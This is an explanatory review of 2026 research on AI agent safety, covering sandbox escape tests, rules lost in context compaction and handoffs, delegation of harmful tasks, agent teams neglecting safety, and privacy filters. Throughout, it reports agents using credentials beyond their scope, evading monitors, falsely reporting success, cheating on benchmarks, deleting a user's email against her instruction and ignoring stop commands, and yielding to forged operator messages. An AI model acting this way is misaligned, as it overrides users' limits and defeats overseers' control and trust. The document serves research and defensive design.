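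The wording of the instruction may also matter, at least for older models. Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) found in *Door's Locked, Try the Window* that a bare prohibition often failed with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while an explicit instruction to stop and report worked reliably.

Lim and Neo's other scenarios produced lower rates. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. When the user only asked questions, the models changed files in 6 to 31 of 100. A DeepSeek model both ran the sessions and judged them, which could bias the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A human checked ten of the locked-file verdicts. The transcripts could settle eight of them, and the human agreed with all eight.

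### The newest figures from developers

Anthropic's recent models overreach much less often than its earlier ones. In November 2026 the company published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most of them, the agent couldn't finish the job without leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

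| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Later that month, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) described Anthropic's test of this behavior in more detail in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. The test, Siren, gives a model a routine job in a flawed sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. The rates depend heavily on what counts as overreach. Four recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow in only 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

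These scenarios are built to tempt the models, and Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't offer the rates as estimates of real-world frequency. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 to 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic can't tell whether the recent models hold back because of this suspicion or because of their training.

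There are fewer results from real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded a monitor in about 2% and severely misrepresented their success in about another 2%. Not all of these cases followed a refusal, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often agents seriously overreach outside tests.

Siren also shows that models reach outside the sandbox less often when they have a safe option. In one version, O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox to the model and added six rules, one of which told it to stop and notify someone if the job required access it didn't have. The models then reached outside 68 to 96% less often. Recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, though Mythos 5 still did in almost a quarter. In another version, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which served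 much the same purpose as the clinic's referral tool, lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

### Hidden tools and refused tools

A designer who wants to withhold a tool can leave it off the tool list or list it and refuse the calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which draws on experience with the open-source coding agent OpenDev, recommends leaving it off: "Make unsafe tools invisible, not blocked". A model that can see a dangerous tool may try to call it, argue for an exception or look for gaps in the rules. If the tool isn't on the list, the model can't do any of this. In the causal gating tests in the previous section, no attack succeeded when the harness hid the tool correctly, which supports Bui's advice as far as attacks go.

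Bui's other argument, that a model can't reason about capabilities it doesn't know exist, is less convincing. A language model knows from training that blood tests exist and that clinics keep the results. If it also has a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, it may search for those results. Hiding a specialized tool therefore works best when the agent's remaining tools are narrow too.

The main drawback of hiding a tool is that the doctor gets no warning that something went unchecked, whereas an agent that is openly refused can tell the doctor exactly what it couldn't check. But an open refusal is also the kind of event that set off the unsafe behavior in *Agent Meltdowns*. None of the experiments here compares hidden and refused tools on the same tasks, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

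A designer can combine the two approaches. In AC4A, an agent that uses a web browser can't see the protected parts of a page, but it sees a cross marking where they are. The clinic could similarly remove the laboratory tool and state in its standing instructions that the results exist, that the agent can't open them and that a doctor can. Anthropic's description of the sandbox and its rules in Siren worked in much the same way. But Bui found that agents attempted impossible actions and got stuck in loops of errors when hints named an unavailable tool as a solution.

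### Do narrow scopes make agents less safe?

These experiments could support the argument that narrowing an agent's scope could make it more dangerous, because a narrower scope means more refusals and a refusal often prompts an agent to overreach. The contrast between runs with and without errors fits this argument. So does the follow-up to ToolPrivBench, in which Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked and in 70.4% when the less powerful tools failed at first.

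However, most of the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* didn't have narrow scopes. Jha and colleagues gave Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code full access to the file system and command line because they believe many people run them that way. The errors prompted the agents to overreach, and the wide access let them succeed. An enforced limit restricts what an agent can do when it behaves badly, even though it can't make the agent behave well. Anthropic makes this argument in its account of how it contains Claude, which treats the chance of a failure and the damage it would cause as separate parts of the risk.

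False denials affect safety as well as convenience, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a scope causes a refusal on 1 task in 100 and, as in *Agent Meltdowns*, the agent overreaches after 65% of refusals and on 0.25% of other tasks. It will then overreach on about 0.9% of all tasks, or 3.6 times as often as with no refusals. The scope still reduces total harm if it cuts the damage from an average incident by more than a factor of 3.6, which seems easy for a scope that prevents an agent from deleting a company's database. But if the scope causes a refusal on 1 task in 10, the agent overreaches about 27 times as often, and the scope has to cut the average damage by more than a factor of about 27 to reduce total harm.

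The reply also assumes that the limit is actually enforced. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so the limit existed only in the prompt.

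Even a perfectly enforced scope doesn't block every bad response to a refusal. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to get a data file, received a web page instead, and reported meaningless findings as though it had analyzed the real data. A scope can't prevent a false report, because writing reports is part of the agent's job. Likewise, a scope can keep the clinic's agent out of the laboratory's system, but if the agent then assumes that the result is normal, it still has permission to renew the prescription.

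## Rules lost in summaries and handoffs

A rule can make up for a missing fact. Suppose the laboratory is running late one morning, and a doctor tells the clinic's agent to refer every patient on tablets that raise potassium until further notice. The agent still can't see any results, but it has a safe action for those patients. The rule helps only while it is in the context. By the afternoon, the agent has handled 200 requests, and the harness has replaced the morning's conversation with a summary that may leave out the doctor's message.

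The rule could also get lost if the agent passed the afternoon's work to a second agent. Either way, a model decides what the next reader needs. Several studies from 2026 found that models pass on the job more reliably than the rules for doing it.

### How compaction works

Most harnesses deal with a full context window through compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied the version in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It works like this:

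1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Harnesses usually set this at 90 to 95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the harness asks the model for a summary that will help it continue. The request covers what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing, what comes next, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
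3. The harness opens a fresh context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to carry on.
4. When that context fills up too, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since.

From the third step on, the model no longer has the original conversation. This rarely hurts the work, because a coding agent can reread its files from disk. But a user's instruction often exists only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suspect that models drop rules because they focus the summary on the next steps. An agent needs to know which file it was editing to continue, but it doesn't need the rule that the billing code is off limits until it has a reason to open that code.

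When a summary or handoff drops a rule, it usually leaves no sign of the omission, so the agent can't tell whether the user never set a limit or set one that was lost. Asking before deleting anything would be safe in both cases, but nothing in the agent's context prompts it to ask.

### Broken rules after one compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. In each session, a message sets a rule, the agent does a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request arrives that would break the rule. For example, the rule may forbid email to anyone outside the company, and the later request is to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The study covered nine rules, seven models and 1,323 sessions, including sessions in which nobody stated a rule.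 These are the shares of sessions in which the agent took the forbidden action:

| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full context | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
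| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending request look routine. But the difference could be chance, since each figure for a single model comes from 27 sessions and the gap is only six sessions.

Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary included it. For five of the models, a separate language model checked each summary for the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary included it, and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Both groups include sessions in which Chen had planted text to disturb the summary, so the share of summaries that kept the rule isn't typical of ordinary use. The difference is still strong evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. A test on GLM-5.1 supports this. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long,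 uncompacted context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to zero.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

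GLM had looked immune, but it broke the rule in more than half of sessions when it worked from another model's summary. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent is a little too strong, because the agent mattered about half as much as the summarizer, at least in these small samples of 15 sessions per agent-summarizer pair. The violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's, averaged over the three agents, and from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek, averaged over the three summarizers. A company that switches to a cheaper model for its summaries can't rely on earlier safety tests of its agent.

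The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. Five of the nine were company policies that no model could guess, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a requirement to write only in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four were rules that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. The doctor's instruction is closer to the company policies, because a model may know from its training that some tablets raise potassium, but not that this clinic's laboratory is running late.

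Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the permitted length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Losses also built up with repeated compaction, and after four rounds agents broke the rule in 78% of sessions. A method that always kept the oldest message prevented every violation, but only because Chen had put the rule in that message, so it wouldn't help with an instruction given later in the session.

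A rule in the system prompt was safe because the harness keeps that text unchanged. Moving the same rule into a user's message raised violations after compaction by 50 points, and moving it into the agent's stored memory raised them by 45. The clinic's permanent rules are therefore fairly secure, but the temporary ones staff add during the day are at risk.

Chen deliberately set tight length limits, which probably raised the rates in the main tests. But the problem also appeared in components that developers use. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of sessions and GLM in 70%, although GLM's summaries had kept the rules in Chen's own harness.

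### Keeping the rule out of the summary

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still in the context. In the main tests, no agent broke a pinned rule, and pinning added about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was merely present in an uncompacted context.

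The harness can pin only rules that it can find and quote, so rules the user left implicit can still be lost. A pinned rule is also text, and other text can override it. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the system's operator and to cancel the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of sessions. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered this to 10%. Chen thinks a full solution needs some way for the operator to exercise authority outside the text that the model reads. Outsiders who can get text into an agent's context can also deliberately make the agent lose a rule.

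Legitimate changes to a rule are difficult too. The doctor's rule was meant to last until further notice, so someone has to unpin it once the laboratory catches up. Otherwise, the agent will keep sending doctors requests that it could handle itself. If the cancellation arrives as an ordinary message, the agent can't easily tell it from a forged one.

### Losses in longer and more realistic work

Salle and colleagues studied jobs that run for hours. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, the agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. Three rules guard against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only once, in the first message, so the agent loses them if a summary leaves them out.

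| Model | Rules missing from the average summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

All three models had received the same request to keep the user's constraints, so the request alone doesn't ensure that they are kept. A language model counted the rules that remained in the summaries. In a check of 110 summaries, it sometimes counted a rule as present when a human reader couldn't find it, and seldom made the opposite mistake, so its errors mostly made the losses look smaller.

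On average, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. A rise is expected because a model that works from an earlier summary can't restore what that summary left out. But some of the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus 4.6 about five times, so late summaries come mostly from models that lose more rules anyway.

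The scores on the finished work showed little of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly, because the goal never changes and the agent can recover most of what it needs from its own files. A developer who tracked only those scores would conclude that compaction does no harm.

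Some agents in these runs began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. Lost rules therefore can't explain why the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead make agents more likely to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it.

To see what happens when a person steers the work, they also examined 44 real coding sessions. They used a language model to list 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and to check whether the next summary still conveyed them. It did for 81%, but the losses were very uneven:

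| Kind of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build (feature requirements) | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone (scope exclusions) | 36.8% |

If later summaries lost constraints at the same rates, about half of all constraints and a quarter of the scope exclusions would remain after three compactions. More may remain than that, because constraints that survive one summary may be more likely to survive the next. The researchers did not measure what the agents did afterwards, so we don't know how many of these losses led to an unwanted action.

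### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction comes from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages in bulk. Screenshots show that it continued even after she told it to stop three times in three minutes, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

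Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes an attempt to delete her emails.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Her account fits the fact that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But she was less sure of it than most retellings suggest. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. The posts that Willison reproduces don't include the summary, which could show whether the instruction was lost. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored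 three new ones, unless the harness held her messages back until the running job had finished.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message such as "continue" that didn't authorize anything. The agent deleted email without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

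The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted email. The agent therefore broke the rule in 37% of sessions when the summary omitted it and 8% when the summary included it, which is close to Chen's result. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions, so the missing rule is only part of the explanation. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the rule didn't correct that. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but it can't confirm what happened to her inbox.

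The inbox experiment led to a larger set of tests, CONPACT, which measures whether side constraints survive compaction. Wang and colleagues define these as instructions that change which ways of doing a task are acceptable without changing its goal. They inserted 15 side constraints into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, and found that on average only 17% survived. Rules about how the agent should reach its answer survived least often. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In a separate test using constraints from real reports of software problems, no method kept more than 28.6%.

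These figures are far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found, probably because the models and the test material differed. CONPACT used mostly small open models. Wang and colleagues placed most constraints at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, much of it stitched together from other people's conversations. In the real coding sessions, the largest group of constraints described what to build, which models hardly ever drop. The two studies' results are closer for the constraints that matter most for safety, which were poorly preserved in both.

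Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarization. With one summarizer, 9% of plainly worded constraints survived in the tool-use sessions. Calling the constraint important raised this to 22%, and adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised it only to 24%. Repeating a constraint or stating it late in the conversation generally helped too. Compacting sooner also helped, though it means compacting more often. With only 10,000 tokens to summarize, the best summarizer kept about 90% of the constraints in the tool-use sessions. A small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of rules preserved over 90% in all three settings.

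### Handoffs that weaken a rule

In compaction, the model summarizes a conversation for its own later use. In a handoff, the reader is a different agent that never had the original text and often has a different job. Suppose one agent at the clinic reviews requests and another issues the renewals. The reviewer finds a dangerous potassium result and notes that nobody should renew the tablets until a doctor has seen the patient. An agent that plans the day's work shortens this to "potassium high, doctor to follow up". The summary keeps the test result but omits the instruction not to renew, so the renewal agent may think the note is about something that someone else is handling.

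Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their main example, a company wants to send a document summary to an outside vendor before a deadline, but the required security review is missing. A reviewer with the full record identifies the problem. The handoff written in the next step describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The last agent, the executor, acknowledges that approval is missing but sends the summary anyway.

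The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes with invented office tasks. The reviewer had correctly identified the problem in every one, so any failure came later. They varied how the handoff treated the blocker, which is their term for a condition that must be met before the action:

| Treatment of the blocker | Handoffs that weakened it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
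| Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized several times over | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compared with a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

These rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers chose treatments they expected to weaken the blocker. They also told the executor to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat, so changing "must" to "maybe" was almost certain to change the action. The experiment does show that models often make this change when they rewrite a note, even though nobody has granted the approval. The models also differed a lot. Across all treatments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

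Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. Without repair, the handoffs led to the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. With the full repair, the rate fell to 0%. The repair restored four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do in the meantime. It also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe one, which accounts for part of the drop.

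A related test restored one item at a time, starting from a rate of 81.2%. Naming the missing approval lowered the rate only to 73.4%, but stating plainly that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. For the clinic, this suggests that a handoff should say that the renewal must not go ahead, not just report the potassium figure.

Instructing the executor to check for authorization worked almost as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs, although the handoff was as bad as before. This protects one decision, but another agent that later reads the same note without such an instruction will be no better off than the first executor was.

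### Details lost in delegation

A handoff can also lose a plain fact. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build working agents for businesses. In its harness, an orchestrator agent interviews a simulated customer, plans the work, and delegates the programming to a sub-agent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions.

The finished program had to read attached documents from a field named "file_data". The orchestrator had this name in its instructions, but in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) it never passed it on. In one build, it told the sub-agent only that the document text would be somewhere in the input. The sub-agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never received the contracts it was supposed to check for policy violations. It still returned answers, and scored 0.37 out of 1. A similar build whose instructions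 mentioned decoding the file data scored 0.50.

All 29 losses occurred in the three kinds of task that involved attachments. Contract checking, whose written specification had no section on input format, accounted for 24 of them. The count is a lower bound on what was lost in handoffs, because the researchers could search for an exact field name but not for a missing business rule or a half-remembered customer preference.

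Stronger models did better. Each model made 18 builds with attachments:

| Model | Builds that lost the field name |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

This is a good sign for current systems, because Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are among the newest models in this section's studies. However, the orchestrator could look up the field name in its own instructions when it delegated the work, which is easier than passing on scope exclusions from a conversation that ended hours ago.

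Splitting a harmful job among several agents can hide its purpose from each of them. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first directly and then through a pair of agents in which the second saw only what the first had delegated. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% as a pair. Part of this increase came from pressure on the delegating agent to meet a target, which the single agent did not face. Without that pressure, the pair's rate was 46.9%, still higher than the single agent's. Missing information explains only some of the remaining gap, because DeepSeek's delegated instructions usually left the harmful intent visible.

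### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team of agents can produce an unsafe result even when each member knows its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

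No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients and discharge 73 to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of $1,445. Single agents chose safety more often than teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model as the single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with the older Opus 4.1.

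Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The manager divided the program into eight modules, and each programmer worked in its own context. Because of this limited view, a programmer with one module might never run the assembled program on patient data and find out that it missed sepsis cases. But when agents in teams did discover a problem, they were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job, which wider access to information wouldn't fix.

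The remedies that worked fit this explanation. In the most reliable one, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program, then put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. That programmer could see the whole system and had permission to act on what it found, while the others could keep to their modules. Reviews by other agents and a group chat didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that safety was its personal responsibility.

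Using a more capable model doesn't necessarily produce a better team. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on another. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from its results on a different task.

### Why designers still separate contexts

Designers split work across contexts for the same reasons they limit a single agent: to contain planted instructions, protect private data and cut unneeded text. Splitting the work also lets several agents run at the same time.

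Delegation can also reduce harm, because the second agent may refuse a task that the first passes on. In Ying and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out 20.4% of the harmful tasks when it worked alone and 4.1% when it worked as a pair. The delegating agent usually declined, and when it did pass something on, the other agent often declined. Delegation made Claude safer but DeepSeek less safe, so its effect depends heavily on what each agent does with the text it receives.

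Separate contexts might keep some rules from being lost in compaction. If helpers do the long stretches of work and report back briefly, the main agent's context fills more slowly, and the user's original instructions can stay in it unchanged. Salle and colleagues propose comparing this arrangement with the best forms of compaction but haven't done so yet. The helpers would still need the instructions that apply to their part of the work.

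The evidence on the quality of the work is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues compared their divided harness with Claude Code, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the program. Without instructions to test and improve its own work, Opus 5 scored 55.7% in the divided harness and 51.7% in Claude Code. With those instructions, it scored 44.7% in the divided harness and 59.1% in Claude Code, but Claude Code used about twice as many tokens.

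The sub-agent needed only one field name, not the whole conversation, to avoid the failure with the attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give it the interface description as a file, so that it no longer relies on the orchestrator to pass the name on. The clinic could do the same with the doctor's message, which is one sentence long.

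## Information withheld for privacy and security

Summaries and handoffs mostly lose information by accident, but designers also withhold it on purpose, to protect the person it describes or to keep an attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. The clinic's ban on laboratory results is a crude example. Newer systems filter information task by task, or even word by word.

### When a flow of information is proper

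The simplest privacy filter always removes certain kinds of information, such as names, addresses and diagnoses. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, called contextual integrity. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) summarizes it as the view that privacy means following the norms for a flow of information, and doesn't require absolute secrecy. Those norms depend on the setting, the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for passing it on.

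It is proper for a laboratory to send a patient's potassium result to her doctor so that he can treat her, but not for the doctor to send it to her employer. Showing the result to the clinic's agent for a prescription renewal looks closer to the first case, since a pharmacist doing the same job would see it. But the agent's model may run on another company's servers, and the patient might not expect that company to receive her result.

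A filter that follows this theory has to take the task into account, which a fixed list of secrets doesn't do. For example, an agent needs a login code to log in, but revealing the code to an agent that is summarizing an email is a leak.

### Two scores for everything on the screen

MINIM is a filter for agents that operate a computer. Such agents often receive the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, headings and text that operating systems provide for screen readers. An agent asked to reply to one email may therefore also receive notifications and the contents of other windows. MINIM runs on the user's device and edits the list before anything goes to the remote model.

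A small model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity measures how much harm disclosure could do, whatever the task. Necessity measures how much the current task needs the element. A fixed rule then applies:

| Necessity | Sensitivity | What MINIM does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any | Removes the element |
| 1 or more | 5 or more | Keeps the element but replaces its sensitive content with a placeholder |
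| 1 or more | Below 5 | Keeps the element unchanged |

Yu and colleagues trained the scoring model on labeled screens. Its training penalty adds the errors in sensitivity to the errors in necessity, and it multiplies each necessity error by

1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10),

where s and n are the element's true sensitivity and necessity, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose λ is 1. An error on a login code that the task doesn't need (s = 10, n = 0) counts double. An error on a potassium result that the task does need (s = 10, n = 10) counts once, the same as an equally large error on a harmless heading. The formula therefore discourages unnecessary disclosure more strongly than it discourages the removal of a decisive fact.

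To test the filter, Yu and colleagues used 662 combinations of a screen and a task from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, into which they had inserted passwords, login codes and notifications. They measured leakage as the amount of sensitive text sent that the task didn't need, relative to sending the whole screen:

| Filter | Needed elements kept | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the least sensitive fifth | 4.0% | 38.0% |
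| Keep the most necessary fifth | 94.5% | 20.3% |
| MINIM | 94.9% | 10.1% |

Filtering by sensitivity alone removed nearly everything the tasks needed and still leaked more than a third of the unneeded sensitive text. MINIM leaked half as much as filtering by necessity alone, partly because it sent less, keeping only about 12% of elements.

The 94.9% figure is less reassuring for a case like the clinic's, because an element counts as kept even if a placeholder has replaced its content. When Yu and colleagues changed the rule to show that content in full, the figure stayed the same. A placeholder does no harm in a password box, which the agent only has to find, but in a laboratory report it hides the number that matters. Yu and colleagues note that other kinds of rewriting could replace the placeholder. At the clinic, the word "high" or "normal" would be enough.

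The necessity labels also depend on how someone describes the task. If they describe it only as renewing a prescription, an annotator could reasonably give the potassium result a zero, and MINIM would remove the result.

### Trimming what the agent sends

An agent can also disclose too much in its own tool calls. In *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather forecast near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer center, although the service needs only "New York, NY". The extra detail suggests that the user has cancer.

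Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks of this kind. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included personal data that the tool didn't need. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

ToolMinimize sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites each call. It can delete a field, make a value less specific, substitute a harmless value or shorten a number such as a map coordinate. Li and Xu score a call by adding up its unneeded personal details, each weighted by its sensitivity and by how little the user can trust the recipient. In their example, a weather request includes a hospital's name, which counts 4, and its street address and postal code, which count 3 each, so the request scores 10 before the rewrite and zero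 after it.

They compared several methods on 60 scenarios:

| Method | Average privacy cost | Scenarios with valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.68 | 100% |
| Standard detector of personal data | 4.29 | 100% |
| Block calls with health or financial data | 3.97 | 37% |
| Block calls with any highly sensitive data | 0.47 | 3% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

The strict filter's 3% follows from the choice of scenarios, since 97% of them contained data that it blocks. The result still shows why blocking whole calls is a poor fit for personal tasks. The user's details are often part of the request, so a filter that can only allow or refuse a call has to leak them or give up the task.

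ToolMinimize's rewritten calls were 100% valid, which means only that they had the right format and kept every field marked as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved maps, and ToolMinimize had removed the addresses the user wanted directions to. On 50 scenarios adapted from other researchers' work, the share with valid calls fell to 60%.

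The maps failures happened because nobody had labeled the addresses as necessary. Without labels, ToolMinimize keeps the fields a tool requires and removes personal data from optional ones. This default is risky in medicine. Suppose the clinic's agent sends a patient's drugs to an outside service that checks for interactions, and the service has an optional field for other conditions. ToolMinimize would remove her kidney disease from the call. The service would then check the drugs as if her kidneys were healthy, and the agent would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

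In an optional extra step, a language model checks whether each detail is essential to the user's task. This step correctly kept the map addresses, so less personal data was removed from those calls. It takes about 800 milliseconds per call, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the basic version.

### Searching for the least disclosure

The filters so far estimate what a task needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, instead measure it by trial and error. For each personal detail in a message there are three options: keep it, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S.") or delete it. The search has two stages:

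1. It deletes each detail on its own, then makes it vaguer on its own. If both changes spoil the model's answer, it keeps that detail for good.
2. It hides the remaining details as thoroughly as the first stage allows and checks the answer. If the answer is worse than before, it restores a little information at a time, trying the most private versions first, and stops at the first version that works.

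With three options for each, ten details allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, so the order matters. A small model sets the order, having been trained to pick the more private of two versions. Its choices matched people's judgments 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when the people mostly agreed with one another.

On real chat messages, GPT-5 gave equally good answers with 85.7% of the personal details deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, only 19.3% could be deleted and 69.7% had to stay unchanged. More capable models can apparently do the same work with less personal information, which strengthens the case for restricting context as models improve.

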